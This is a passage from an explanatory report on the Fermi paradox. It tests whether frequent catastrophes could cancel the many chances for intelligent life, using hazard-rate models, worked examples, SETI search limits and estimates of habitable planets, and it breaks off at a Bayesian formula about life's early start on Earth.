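# Can many chances for life and frequent catastrophes explain why intelligent life looks rare?

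## The silence, and the argument from many chances and high hazard

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between good reasons to expect intelligent life elsewhere in the universe and the lack of any evidence for it. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1950 where everybody was. Fermi never published on it. According to *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026), David Viewing seems to have been the first to spell out the conflict, in 1975. The reasons to expect intelligent life are roughly that planets are common, the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere, life appeared early in Earth's history, and the Galaxy is old enough for other technological species to have arisen billions of years before us. Yet nobody has found a confirmed sign of intelligent life beyond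 Earth, either in the Solar System or farther away. David Brin named this absence the "Great Silence" in 1983, and this report calls it "the silence" for short.

One of many competing explanations is that life and intelligence get many chances to arise, but destructive events are so frequent that almost none of the life that arises survives for long. To judge this explanation, we need to know how silent the sky is and do a simple calculation with the rates at which life arises and is destroyed.

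### What the searches have covered

Astronomers have searched for artificial radio signals since 1960. They mostly look for narrowband signals, which occupy a much narrower range of frequencies than any natural source can produce. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot 2026) describes one of the more thorough searches, which used the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope to observe more than 70,000 stars. It detected about 100 million candidate signals, all from human technology. If a search of n stars finds nothing, then at 95% confidence at most about 3/n of stars have a detectable transmitter. After correcting for signals that the software would miss, Margot puts the limit at 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one star in 16,000, for stars within 20,000 light years. That limit applies only to transmitters that beam at Earth all the time, in the right frequency band, with an effective power more than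 2,000 times that of the old Arecibo planetary radar.

Other searchers look for waste heat. A civilisation that captured much of its galaxy's starlight would have to give off that energy as infrared radiation. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) reports no detections among 129 galaxies. At 95% confidence, fewer than 2.6% of such galaxies hold structures that intercept a quarter of the starlight. The limit is weaker, at 14.6%, for structures that intercept a twentieth of it.

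Radio searches have covered only a tiny fraction of the space in which a signal could be found. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, treated this space as a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions: three of position, plus sensitivity, frequency, bandwidth, polarisation and how often the signal repeats. They calculated that the large surveys had together covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it, which they compared to 8,000 litres out of all Earth's oceans. Newer work has not changed this much. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, have begun to watch the point directly opposite the Sun in the sky, from which a distant observer would see Earth cross the Sun's face. They found nothing in three pilot nights. The full survey should take about four years and would cover between 5 × 10⁻²¹ and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of the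 haystack, or 7 to 40 litres of ocean.

Wright and colleagues admit that they chose the haystack's boundaries somewhat arbitrarily, and wider boundaries would make the fraction searched smaller. As Margot's result shows, a search that covers a tiny fraction can still set a useful limit, because ruling out a Galaxy crowded with bright, constant beacons doesn't require checking every frequency at every moment. Still, the radio silence rules out only loud, persistent transmitters, and not all of those.

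The Solar System gives stronger evidence. Crawford argues that Earth has never been taken over, because our evolutionary history is intact. This is odd if spacefaring species have been common, because settling the Galaxy should not take long. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, puts the time at one million to 100 million years, whereas Earth is 4.5 billion years old, and cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is almost two billion years older than ours. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the same reasoning to the universe. But the Solar System could have been visited even if Earth was never settled. Wright and colleagues point out that humans can reach almost any place on Earth within days and have left no obvious mark on most of them, and that hardly anyone has looked for alien machines among the planets.

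### Births and lifetimes

The usual tool for organising guesses about other civilisations is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961. In the form that Long (2019), in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*, gives, it reads

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals we could detect now, and R is the rate at which stars form. A fraction fp of stars have planets, and ne is the number of planets per such star that could support life. Life begins on a fraction fl of those planets, and a fraction fi of the planets with life produce intelligence. A fraction fc of intelligent species release detectable signs of themselves, and they do so for an average time L. Astronomers have measured R and fp fairly well, but Long remarks that we have no way of knowing fl, fi and fc.

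The product of every factor in the Drake equation except L is the number of new civilisations per year, so N = birth rate × lifetime. Crawford shows that N can be small even if many civilisations have existed. He assumes, very optimistically, that one new civilisation appears in the Galaxy every year and that each lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would then exist at any moment, one for every 100 million stars, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light years away. Yet some ten billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history, enough for a tenth of all stars to have had one.

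Births and deaths come at random, not on schedule as the short form treats them. The simplest way to describe this is with a constant rate, which makes an event equally likely in any two equal stretches of time, whatever has happened before. Such events form a Poisson process. Let h be the hazard rate, the expected number of destructive events per unit of time at a site (a planet or moon on which life could begin). If a period t is divided into n short pieces, the chance of an event in each piece is about ht/n, so the chance of no event in the whole period is about (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−ht) as the pieces get shorter.

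Suppose 1,000 sites each face destructive events at a constant average rate of one per 100 million years. After 100 million years, about 368 sites have escaped, since exp(−1) is 0.368. After 500 million years, about seven have. After a billion years, the chance that any site remains untouched is below 5%. Because the rate is constant, each of the seven sites that escaped for 500 million years still has a 37% chance of escaping the next 100 million.

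The same arithmetic applies to the origin of life. If life arises at a site at a constant rate λ, the chance that it has done so by time t is 1 − exp(−λt). *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (Kipping, 2021) models both the births and the collapses of civilisations. If births occur randomly at a constant rate and each civilisation faces a constant hazard of collapse, the number alive fluctuates around an average equal to the birth rate divided by that hazard. When lifetimes are short compared with the age of the Galaxy, extinct civilisations far outnumber living ones.

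The hazard need not be constant. Glade, Ballet and Bastien showed in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters* (2011) that the average number of civilisations is the birth rate times the area under the survival curve, whatever the curve's shape. But Kipping and Lewis noted in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) that the birth-and-death model breaks down at the optimistic end, where it allows civilisations to outnumber stars.

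### The argument

With these pieces in place, the argument from many chances and high hazard goes like this:

1. There are very many sites.
2. Life and intelligence arise readily at them.
3. Destructive events are frequent.
4. Almost no lineage lasts long enough for anyone to notice it.

Conclusion: intelligent life looks rare although it often begins.

Most of the difficulty lies in the step from frequent destruction to almost no survivors. This step requires ht, where t is the time a lineage takes to become noticeable, to be large enough to offset the number of sites. "Frequent" therefore has no meaning without a value for t. The claim that intelligence arises readily also makes it harder to claim that destruction prevents it from lasting, because the faster intelligence arises, the shorter the quiet spell it needs and the more violent the typical site has to be. Finally, the hazard must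 not fall too soon. Ćirković assumes that an advanced civilisation becomes immune to natural hazards such as impacts and supervolcanoes. If that happens before it becomes noticeable, natural catastrophes alone cannot explain the silence.

"Rare" can mean that intelligent life rarely begins, rarely lasts, or is rarely seen. In the short Drake equation, a low birth rate makes it rare in the first sense and a short lifetime makes it rare in the second. Whether we see it also depends on factors outside the equation, such as distance, the sensitivity of our telescopes, and whether a signal crosses Earth while we listen. In Crawford's optimistic Galaxy, intelligent life begins ten billion times but is short-lived and has no neighbour within easy range, so it is extremely common in the first sense and rare in the other two.

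In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) built a model that similarly shows how life can be rare in one sense but not another. Each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a space age. In their Earth-like example, each living stage had a one-in-ten chance of ending in extinction, and a space age lasted 1,000 years on average. Around Sun-like stars in mid-life, 98.7% of habitable planets then had primitive life, about 0.1% had intelligent life, and fewer than one in 100,000 was in a space age. The chance that a signal from within 500 light years had reached us in our 65 years of listening was 23%. When they cut the extinction chances for the two later stages to one in a hundred, their upper bound on that chance rose from 27% to 100%, because a civilisation that falls back without dying out can return to its space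 age again and again. The model doesn't include travel between planets, so it can help explain the missing signals but not why the Solar System is unsettled.

### Where the hazard could strike

It matters a great deal when the destruction comes.

Before complex life exists, a catastrophe has to wipe out microbes, which are hard to kill. The planet would have to lose its habitable climate or be nearly sterilised. Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver have proposed a "Gaian bottleneck", in which planets lose their habitable climates because young life often fails to evolve fast enough to help keep them stable.

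Once complex life exists, less severe catastrophes are enough to interrupt the development of intelligence. In *Fermi and Lotka*, Peacock (2018) lists asteroid and comet impacts, nearby supernovae, stellar flares, massive volcanism and emergent disease. Many of these would be resets, which send life back to an earlier stage from which it can advance again. Fewer would be terminal catastrophes, which end a site's prospects for good. In James Annis's 1999 model, gamma-ray bursts act as resets, repeatedly setting life back across the whole Galaxy.

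Once a species develops technology, the hazards also include nuclear war, ecological collapse and other self-inflicted disasters. The relevant period also shrinks, from hundreds of millions of years to perhaps thousands. At the rate that emptied the thousand sites above, one event per 100 million years, only one civilisation in 10,000 would be destroyed within 10,000 years, so late destruction would be common only if the hazard were far higher. If late destruction were almost certain, it would be a late Great Filter. The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter leads to a civilisation that spreads through space.

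The conclusion also depends on when catastrophes strike. If they nearly always strike before intelligence evolves, life begins often but intelligence rarely appears. The full conclusion, that intelligent life keeps arising and vanishing in the Galaxy, requires a hazard that acts after intelligence has appeared.

### Earlier versions and rivals

Sebastian von Hoerner and Iosif Shklovsky already argued for the self-destruction version during the Cold War, and Ćirković traces versions with natural hazards through Clarke in 1981 and Annis in 1999. His early paper *Cosmic Irony* gives perhaps the bleakest version, in which random astrophysical catastrophes exterminate the overwhelming majority of all life forms that ever emerge. He also gives the standard objection to such explanations, that they need many unconnected local disasters to produce the same result everywhere, and he prefers catastrophes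 that hit large parts of the Galaxy at once.

Peacock comes closest to the argument as numbered above. He starts with a large pool of candidate species in an "always-dangerous universe", and his argument requires a long series of threats but no single decisive barrier. But he assumes that the number of survivors falls as an inverse power of the number of threats, a pattern called Lotka's law, which describes how many papers scientists publish. This decline is much slower than exp(−ht). With an exponent of 2, one species in 10,000 survives 100 threats; if each threat were an independent coin toss, fewer than one in 10³⁰ would. Peacock offers the law as a working hypothesis by analogy and gives no mechanism by which it would apply to planets.

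Several rival explanations need no catastrophes. On the "rare Earth" view, simple life is common, but complex life needs an unusual set of planetary conditions. A related idea is that evolution had to pass hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that, given our uncertainty about the Drake factors, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone. The zoo hypothesis holds that other technological species exist and deliberately hide from us. Crawford considers this and the rarity of technological species the only viable answers. Settlement might also spread unevenly and leave us in a large empty region. Or signals may have reached Earth and we missed them, a possibility that *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) examines.

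Spahn and Teufl's model shows how hard it is to choose among explanations from the absence of signals alone. They drew 100,000 random combinations of stage lengths and extinction chances and kept those in which the chance of contact was at most 5%. Frequent extinction of all life was over-represented among them, which gives the argument from high hazard some support. But long waits for life or intelligence to emerge, often more than a billion years, and short space ages were over-represented too. The combinations formed a continuum with no separate clusters.

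## How often catastrophe must strike to cancel many chances

Suppose that N sites each stay habitable for a time T, and that intelligence appears at a site only after a time τ without a catastrophe. Suppose also that catastrophes strike each site independently at the same constant rate h.

If every catastrophe is terminal, a site gets one attempt. It succeeds if nothing strikes during the first stretch τ, which has a chance of exp(−hτ), so the expected number of successes is

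N × exp(−hτ)

If every catastrophe is a reset that sends life back to the start, a site can try again. One attempt begins when the site becomes habitable and another begins after each catastrophe, but an attempt that begins later than T − τ runs out of time. A site therefore makes 1 + h(T − τ) timely attempts on average, and each has the same chance exp(−hτ) of running undisturbed. The expected number of successes is

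N × [1 + h(T − τ)] × exp(−hτ)

When catastrophes are frequent, the 1 hardly matters and the count is about N × h(T − τ) × exp(−hτ). Asmussen, Ivanovs and Rønn Nielsen (2015) derive the general form of this count, for hazards that change over time, in *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems*. They were interested in computer programs that must restart after every failure, but the same mathematics applies to a planet.

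### A worked example

This example uses T = 5 billion years, τ = 2.5 billion years and ten billion sites, a round number for the Galaxy. With terminal catastrophes, the expected number of successes falls to one when hτ equals 23.0, the natural logarithm of ten billion, which means one catastrophe about every 109 million years. With resets, hτ has to reach 26.3, or one catastrophe about every 95 million years. The average site then has 53 catastrophes, 26 of them early enough to leave time for another full attempt. These retries multiply the expected successes by 27, but a hazard 14% higher than in the terminal case is enough to cancel that gain.

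The number of sites matters just as little, because the required hazard depends on it only logarithmically. With resets, raising the number of sites from ten billion to 10²⁰ less than doubles the required hazard, to about one catastrophe every 50 million years. If the figure of ten billion is wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, the critical interval stays between 75 and 131 million years.

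The argument from high hazard therefore does not require a precise value of N. However, the number of successes is very sensitive to the catastrophe rate. At one catastrophe per 200 million years, the ten billion sites would produce about 500,000 successes. At one per 50 million years, the expected number is one in ten billion. A high hazard can still leave a crowded Galaxy, and intelligence exists but is rare only within a narrow range of hazards. For between 1 and 1,000 successes, the interval between catastrophes must be 95 to 131 million years.

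Even when the expected number of successes is one, there is a 63% chance that at least one site other than ours succeeds. This is because the sites are independent, so for a given catastrophe rate, our own success doesn't change the odds elsewhere. For a 95% chance that no other site succeeds, the interval between catastrophes must shrink from 95 to about 85 million years.

*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (Sandora 2019) uses a rougher formula for resets. It divides a planet's habitable lifetime into blocks of length τ and calculates the chance that at least one block passes undisturbed. The example has two blocks, and the formula gives a critical interval of about 105 million years. This differs from 95 million because the formula counts only quiet stretches that begin at the edge of a block, while a quiet stretch can begin after any catastrophe.

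### How long the quiet stretch must be

The value of τ matters far more than N, since the critical hazard is nearly proportional to 1/τ. Published values of τ differ by a factor of 45. Sandora takes the time that intelligence needs to be about 100 million years. A simulation of the Galaxy in *Advanced Aspects of the Galactic Habitability* (2019) uses 600 million years, assuming that the evolution of complex life and intelligence on Earth was typical. In *Evolution of galaxy habitability* (2016), the value for our own species is 4.5 billion years, roughly the age of the Earth.

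The table gives the average interval between catastrophes that brings ten billion sites, each habitable for 5 billion years, down to one expected success.

| Unbroken time needed | Terminal catastrophes | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 4.3 million years | 3.3 million years |
| 600 million years | 26 million years | 21 million years |
| 2.15 billion years | 93 million years | 81 million years |
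| 2.5 billion years | 109 million years | 95 million years |
| 4.5 billion years | 195 million years | 185 million years |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a catastrophe destroys. If it kills everything down to the last microbe, evolution has to start over, and τ is billions of years. If it kills only animals, τ is the time from the first animals to a technological species, which was roughly 600 million years on Earth. Milder catastrophes therefore have to strike more often to cancel as many chances, about every 21 million years instead of every 95 or 185 million. Combining the long τ of a total reset with the frequency of milder events would be a mistake. Sandora puts the average interval between mass extinctions on Earth at around 90 million years, close to the 95 million of the example, but none of those extinctions wiped out all life. With Sandora's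 own τ of 100 million years, even total resets every 90 million years would leave practically every site successful.

The row for 2.15 billion years comes from a supernova model in *Extending Galactic Habitable Zone Modeling to Include the Emergence of Intelligent Life* (2015). *The Habitability of our Evolving Galaxy* (Gowanlock and Morrison, 2018) reviews the model, which treats the gaps between nearby, sterilising supernovae as windows of opportunity and counts the planets in a window of at least 2.15 billion years. Supernovae are more frequent towards the centre of the Galaxy, but planets are also more numerous there, and the inner Galaxy has the most windows whatever minimum length the model requires.

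This ranking would be very surprising if supernovae came close to the critical rate. Near that rate, a hazard only 10% higher cuts the number of successes by a factor of about thirteen, and the inner Galaxy could hardly have enough extra planets to make up for a much higher hazard. The result makes sense only if most planets go for billions of years between sterilising supernovae, so that the exponential factor reduces their chances only slightly. In this model at least, supernovae are not what makes intelligent life rare, though other catastrophes might be.

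### Quiet sites and quiet periods

Real sites do not all face the same hazard, and the average can mislead badly. If most sites are reset at the critical rate of once per 95 million years, but one in a thousand faces half that hazard, those ten million quiet sites would produce about 270 successes, against about one from all the others. The argument therefore works only if the hazard is high even at the quietest sites. Sandora remarks that our universe varies enough to offer a system that is unusually quiet in several respects at once.

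The same goes for time. When the hazard varies, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a period τ is exp(−A), where A is the hazard integrated over that period, so most successes come from the longest lulls. Asmussen and colleagues prove that a gap of length τ is certain to come eventually, even under a rising hazard, if the hazard grows more slowly than (log t)/τ, where t is the time elapsed. A constant hazard, however high, therefore only delays success, and catastrophes can cancel many chances only because planets do not stay habitable for ever.

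Wang and Lu (2026), in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*, study tasks that must restart from nothing after each random catastrophe. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and catastrophes strike at rate h, the mean time to completion is (1 − p)/(hp). In the example with one reset per 95 million years, the mean is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ years per site. They also prove that when p is small, the completion time closely follows an exponential distribution, so a planet whose life has failed for four billion years is no closer to success than it was after one billion.

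### Steps with no minimum duration

All the figures so far are based on evolution needing exactly τ. Suppose instead that intelligence requires five memoryless steps, meaning that the chance of each step happening in a given interval doesn't depend on how long life has already waited for it. If each step takes 0.5 billion years on average, the total still averages 2.5 billion years.

While life waits for the next step, two things can happen: the step, at a rate λ of two per billion years, or a catastrophe, at rate h. The step comes first with probability λ/(λ + h). For an attempt to succeed, the step has to come first five times in a row, which has probability (λ/(λ + h))⁵. Each catastrophe starts a new attempt, so a site makes about hT attempts, and the expected number of successes is about

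N × hT × (λ/(λ + h))⁵

For ten billion sites, the five-step formula gives a single success only when a catastrophe strikes about every 0.9 million years. That is roughly a hundred times as often as in the fixed-time example, although evolution takes equally long on average in both. At one catastrophe per 95 million years, where the fixed-time formula gives a single success, the five-step formula gives about 50 million.

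The number of sites, N, also matters more with five memoryless steps than with a fixed time, because the required hazard grows with the fourth root of N instead of its logarithm. Cancelling 10²⁰ sites would take a catastrophe about every 2,800 years. Retries matter more too. If each catastrophe permanently ended a site's chances, cancelling ten billion sites would take one only about every 5 million years.

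### Why the minimum duration matters so much

Wang and Lu give the general formula behind both cases. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the average of exp(−hT₀), where T₀ is the time the task would take without catastrophes. If T₀ is always τ, this is exp(−hτ). If T₀ varies, the quickest attempts dominate the average because exp(−hT₀) is much larger for them. Among all distributions of T₀ with the same mean, a fixed duration gives the lowest chance of success, because exp(−hT₀) is convex in T₀ and so its average is never less than its value at the mean.

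Under the five-step model, about one site in 440,000 would complete all five steps in its first 100 million years by luck. Among ten billion sites, more than 20,000 would therefore need only a short period without catastrophe, compared with none under the fixed-time model.

A memoryless step has no partial progress for a catastrophe to destroy. If intelligence needed only one such step, with a mean wait of 2.5 billion years, a site would average two successes in 5 billion years however often catastrophes struck. With five steps, a catastrophe can destroy only the steps already completed. As the number of steps grows and each gets shorter, the total time varies less and the result approaches the fixed-time case. Twenty memoryless steps averaging 125 million years each give a critical interval of about 42 million years.

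The lucky sites would have to evolve technology very quickly, though. When catastrophes strike every 0.9 million years, the rare successful attempt takes about 4.5 million years for all five steps. In the case of 10²⁰ sites, it takes about 14,000 years. Life cannot get from the start of evolution to technology in 14,000 years. The memoryless model describes waiting for a rare event reasonably well, but it cannot hold over times this short.

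For catastrophes to cancel many chances, there must be some minimum time that intelligent life needs to evolve, however lucky a planet is. Bodies take time to grow, populations take time to spread, and some changes involve a whole planet. Gowanlock and Morrison note that photosynthesising microbes built up the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere, and that without it there would probably be no animals on land. A lucky mutation can start that process early, but the oxygen still takes a long time to build up.

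Even a short minimum time greatly changes how often catastrophe must strike. In the table below, every attempt needs a fixed minimum time plus five equal memoryless steps, and the total always averages 2.5 billion years. There are again ten billion sites, with resets.

| Minimum duration | Critical interval between catastrophes |
|---|---|
| none | 0.9 million years |
| 10 million years | 2.5 million years |
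| 100 million years | 10 million years |
| 500 million years | 33 million years |
| 2.5 billion years (no variation) | 95 million years |

A minimum of 100 million years is only 4% of the average duration, yet it raises the critical interval more than tenfold. The argument from high hazard therefore depends on the shortest time in which evolution could produce intelligence from the point to which catastrophes return it, a number that hardly anyone discusses. The average time and the time it took on Earth are much less informative. Earth is our only example, and its time gives an upper limit on the minimum.

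### Setbacks that are less than total

Real catastrophes may undo only part of life's progress. *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence* (2008) describes a simulation in which life advances through a series of stages, and each reset either sends it back one stage or, with a set probability, exterminates it.

When catastrophes are frequent, those that set life back a single stage do only slightly less harm than those that destroy all progress. With the five memoryless steps and a catastrophe every 95 million years, the mean wait for intelligence is about 915 billion years if each catastrophe destroys all progress and about 584 billion years if each undoes one step. The difference is small because catastrophes come so much faster than the steps that life nearly always falls back to the start anyway. At the critical rate for ten billion sites, the two versions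 agree almost exactly.

It matters much more whether completed steps can be lost at all. Suppose they are permanent, and a catastrophe erases only progress on the current step. If the steps are memoryless, there is no such progress to lose, and catastrophes have no effect. If each step takes exactly 500 million years, catastrophes still matter, because evolution needs five separate stretches of that length without one. One catastrophe about every 68 million years would then limit ten billion sites to one success, which is not very different from the 95 million years for total resets.

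Sandora favours a milder "setback" model, in which a mass extinction leaves the planet impoverished for about 10 million years and evolution then carries on from where it was. The fraction of biospheres that reach intelligence is about 1 − hr, where h is the extinction rate and r is the recovery time. With an extinction every 90 million years, that is 89% of the maximum, so extinctions barely matter. The fraction collapses only when extinctions come faster than life can recover. At one per 7.7 million years, it is about one in a hundred billion. This threshold is also sharp, but reaching it takes an extinction rate about twelve times that in the fixed-time example.

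Catastrophes might even help life diversify. For example, mammals might never have spread if the dinosaurs had survived. According to the intermediate disturbance hypothesis, which ecologists have found to hold in some ecosystems, diversity is greatest when disturbances are neither too rare nor too frequent. Sandora also models this case.

Whether catastrophes help or hinder the evolution of intelligent life depends partly on whether evolution tends to get trapped in dead ends, a possibility that Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall have explored with a Markov model. Restarting a process can shorten its average completion time when attempts often get stuck, so that some take far longer than others. *Stochastic Resetting and Applications* (2019), a review of processes that restart at random times, explains that some tasks have an optimal rate of resetting, at which the standard deviation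 of the completion time equals its mean. Wang and Lu point out that restarting never speeds up a chain of equal memoryless steps, because its completion time varies too little. For five steps, the standard deviation is only 45% of the mean.

### Spahn and Teufl's simulated scenarios

Spahn and Teufl ask a related question about signals, using a four-stage model in which a planet's chance of leaving a stage does not depend on how long it has been there. When a planet leaves the primitive-life stage, life dies out with probability α and otherwise becomes intelligent. Intelligent life falls back to primitive life with probability β and otherwise enters a space age. A space age ends in a fall to primitive life with probability γ and otherwise in a return to intelligent life without interstellar communication. The model does not allow intelligent life to vanish in one jump, because Spahn and Teufl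 reason that even the great extinctions on Earth were gradual and hit complex life first. They raise the odds of total extinction by a further factor on planets around red dwarfs, the most common and most violent stars.

Spahn and Teufl call their 500-light-year radius arbitrary but generous, because leakage like Earth's would be detectable only from less than ten light years away. Using their figures for the density of stars, a sphere of that radius contains about 2.1 million stars. If a fifth of those stars have a habitable planet, the sphere contains about 420,000 habitable sites.

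They repeated their 100,000 random draws for each assumed share of stars with a habitable planet. The average length ranged from one million to ten billion years for the lifeless and primitive stages, from 1,000 to ten million years for the intelligent stage, and from 10 to 10,000 years for the space age. The three extinction probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows the median upper bound on the chance of contact. In "Earth-like" scenarios, a space age takes about 4.5 billion years to emerge and lasts at least 100 years.

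| Stars with a habitable planet | All scenarios | Earth-like scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 41.6% | 5.4% |
| 10% to 60%, pooled | 21.3% | 3.4% |

The medians are less informative than they look. Most scenarios make contact either very unlikely or nearly certain, so the median depends heavily on how many of each kind the chosen ranges include. Spahn and Teufl acknowledge that the ranges are arbitrary. They draw extinction probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the average 50%, five times the value in their Earth-like example.

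If a fifth of stars have a habitable planet, the model keeps the chance of contact to 5% or less only when a space age takes at least about a billion years to emerge on average and the three extinction probabilities add up to at least about 0.6. Many scenarios that meet both conditions still predict contact.

The second limit is less certain than the first. The sum includes the extra extinction around red dwarfs, which raises it in most scenarios, and under the stated ranges only about 200 of the 100,000 scenarios should fall below 0.6. A larger sample might find a few silent scenarios below that value.

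It would be easy to read the second limit as saying that catastrophes must be frequent. But α, β and γ are not hazard rates, although Spahn and Teufl call them "extinction rates". They are the probabilities that a stage ends in a fall when it does end, and to get a rate per year one has to divide by the average length of the stage. In the Earth-like example all three equal 0.1, and the resulting hazards differ by a factor of four million:

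| Stage | Average length | Chance of ending in a fall | Implied hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive life | 4 billion years | 0.1 | one per 40 billion years |
| Intelligent life | 1 million years | 0.1 | one per 10 million years |
| Space age | 1,000 years | 0.1 | one per 10,000 years |

Even if α were raised to 0.9, total extinction would occur only once per 4.4 billion years of primitive life, almost fifty times less often than the resets in the fixed-time example. Because the average length of the stage stays the same and nine exits in ten would now lead to extinction, the rate of advance to intelligence would also drop from one per 4.4 billion years to one per 40 billion. High extinction in this model therefore also means that intelligence arises slowly, so the simulation cannot separate the two explanations.

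The absence of signals is also much easier to explain than the absence of settlers, whom the model leaves out. In the Earth-like example, the chance of contact from within 300 light years is only 5.5%, yet the same settings imply that roughly two-thirds of the habitable planets around Sun-like stars six billion years old have already had a space age. We don't hear those civilisations because a space age lasts 1,000 years and has to coincide with our 65 years of listening. If even one of them had become an expanding civilisation, one that settles other star systems and keeps spreading, it would not have needed to coincide with our listening, and the 500-light-year limit would not apply to it. To explain why nobody has settled the Solar System, the hazard has to limit the number of successes across all the sites in the Galaxy and over billions of years, which is the problem the formulas for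 N sites describe.

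## How many chances life has had to begin

The previous section assumed a round number of ten billion sites in the Galaxy, with evolution starting on every one. Astronomers can roughly check the number of sites, but how readily life begins on them is much harder to judge, because Earth is the only example.

### Counting habitable planets

Astronomers call the average number of potentially habitable rocky planets per Sun-like star "eta-Earth". "Potentially habitable" means only that a planet is roughly as big as Earth and orbits in the habitable zone, the range of distances from its star at which a rocky planet with an atmosphere like ours could have liquid water on its surface. Nobody knows whether the planets in these counts have any air or water. Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, stress that an Earth-sized planet in the zone may still be uninhabitable, and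 that some habitable planets may lie outside it.

The limits of the habitable zone also depend on which assumptions researchers choose. One widely used climate model puts the conservative zone in the Solar System between 0.99 and 1.70 times Earth's distance from the Sun, so Earth is only just inside it. A wider, optimistic version assumes that Venus and Mars both had surface water early on. Studies also differ on which planets to count, with the minimum radius ranging from 0.5 to 1 times Earth's and the maximum from 1.5 to 2 times.

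Nearly all the estimates come from NASA's Kepler space telescope, which monitored more than 150,000 stars from 2009 to 2013 for the slight dimming caused by a planet crossing in front. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the Kepler team's final analysis gave 0.37 to 0.60 planets per star in the conservative zone and 0.58 to 0.88 in the optimistic one. Some newer figures are much lower. *ExoMOD I. A Forward Model for the Orbital Architecture* (2026) estimates that 17% of Kepler's stars have such a planet. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026) corrects for faint companion stars, which make planets look smaller than they are. It gives 0.11 planets per star in the conservative zone and 0.17 in the optimistic one if the planets orbit the fainter star of each pair. Those figures rise to 0.16 and 0.25 if unseen companions are as common in Kepler's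 sample as among stars in general.

Published values of η⊕ differ by more than a factor of ten, for reasons explained in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025). Kepler had to record three crossings to count a planet, so it could not detect one with a year longer than 710 days, and the habitable zones of many stars extend beyond that. Most of the stars flickered more than the Sun does. An electronic flaw also produced false signals that repeated every 372.5 days, in step with the telescope's orbit and very close to the year of an Earth twin. Analysts therefore have to extrapolate from larger planets on shorter orbits, and Fernandes and colleagues note that adding or removing a single candidate can change the estimate by a factor of two or three. According to *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation* (2026), astronomers have not yet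 identified a true Earth analogue around a Sun-like star.

For a rough total, suppose that the Galaxy has 100 billion stars, a fifth of them Sun-like and three-quarters red dwarfs. For red dwarfs, *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) uses 0.20 planets per star. Planets in the habitable zones of these stars probably always keep the same side facing the star, and we don't know whether that rules out life.

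| Stars | Planets per star | Planets in the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-like, lowest estimate above | 0.11 | 2 billion |
| Sun-like, Kepler team, conservative zone | 0.37–0.60 | 7–12 billion |
| Sun-like, Kepler team, optimistic zone | 0.58–0.88 | 12–18 billion |
| Red dwarfs | 0.20 | 15 billion |

The total is therefore between two billion and 33 billion, and ten billion is a reasonable middle value. As the previous section showed, using a different value from this range hardly changes how often catastrophes must strike.

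The share of these planets on which life begins matters far more, because it could be almost anything. If it is one in ten billion, the Galaxy has about one planet with life, and catastrophes aren't needed to explain why intelligent life looks rare. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues found estimates of the probability of abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, that span about 100 orders of magnitude.

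### Why an early start proves less than it seems to

Earth had oceans by about 4.4 to 4.2 billion years ago, and the earliest evidence of life dates from between 4.1 and 3.5 billion years ago. Because life began early in the planet's history, many people have concluded that it begins easily.

However, we could not have observed a late start to life on Earth. Evolution took about four billion years to get from the first cells to humans. If it always takes a few billion years, intelligent observers will find that life began early on their planet, however rare abiogenesis is.

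Suppose there are a million copies of the young Earth, life begins at an average rate of once per trillion years on each, and it must begin within three billion years for observers to have evolved by now. Life then begins in time on about 3,000 of the planets. It is about equally likely to begin at any time in that period, so it begins within the first 200 million years on roughly 200 of them. Life therefore starts early on about one in fifteen of the planets with observers.

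If abiogenesis instead happens once per 50 million years, life begins in time on practically all the planets, and on 98% of them it begins within the first 200 million years. An early start is therefore about fifteen times as likely at the fast rate as at the slow one. If we had picked a planet before life began and then watched, the ratio would have been about 5,000.

Assuming that abiogenesis is even rarer does not make the two cases easier to tell apart. If life began on a planet only once per trillion trillion years, hardly any planet would have life, but life would still have started early on one in fifteen of the planets with observers.

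Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, put this reasoning into a formula. Let λ be the emergence rate of life on a lifeless planet, a the time from when Earth became habitable to the earliest evidence of life, and b the longest that life could have waited and still left time for observers. The probability of a start as early as ours, given that observers exist, is

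[1 − exp(−λa)] / [1 − exp(−λb)]

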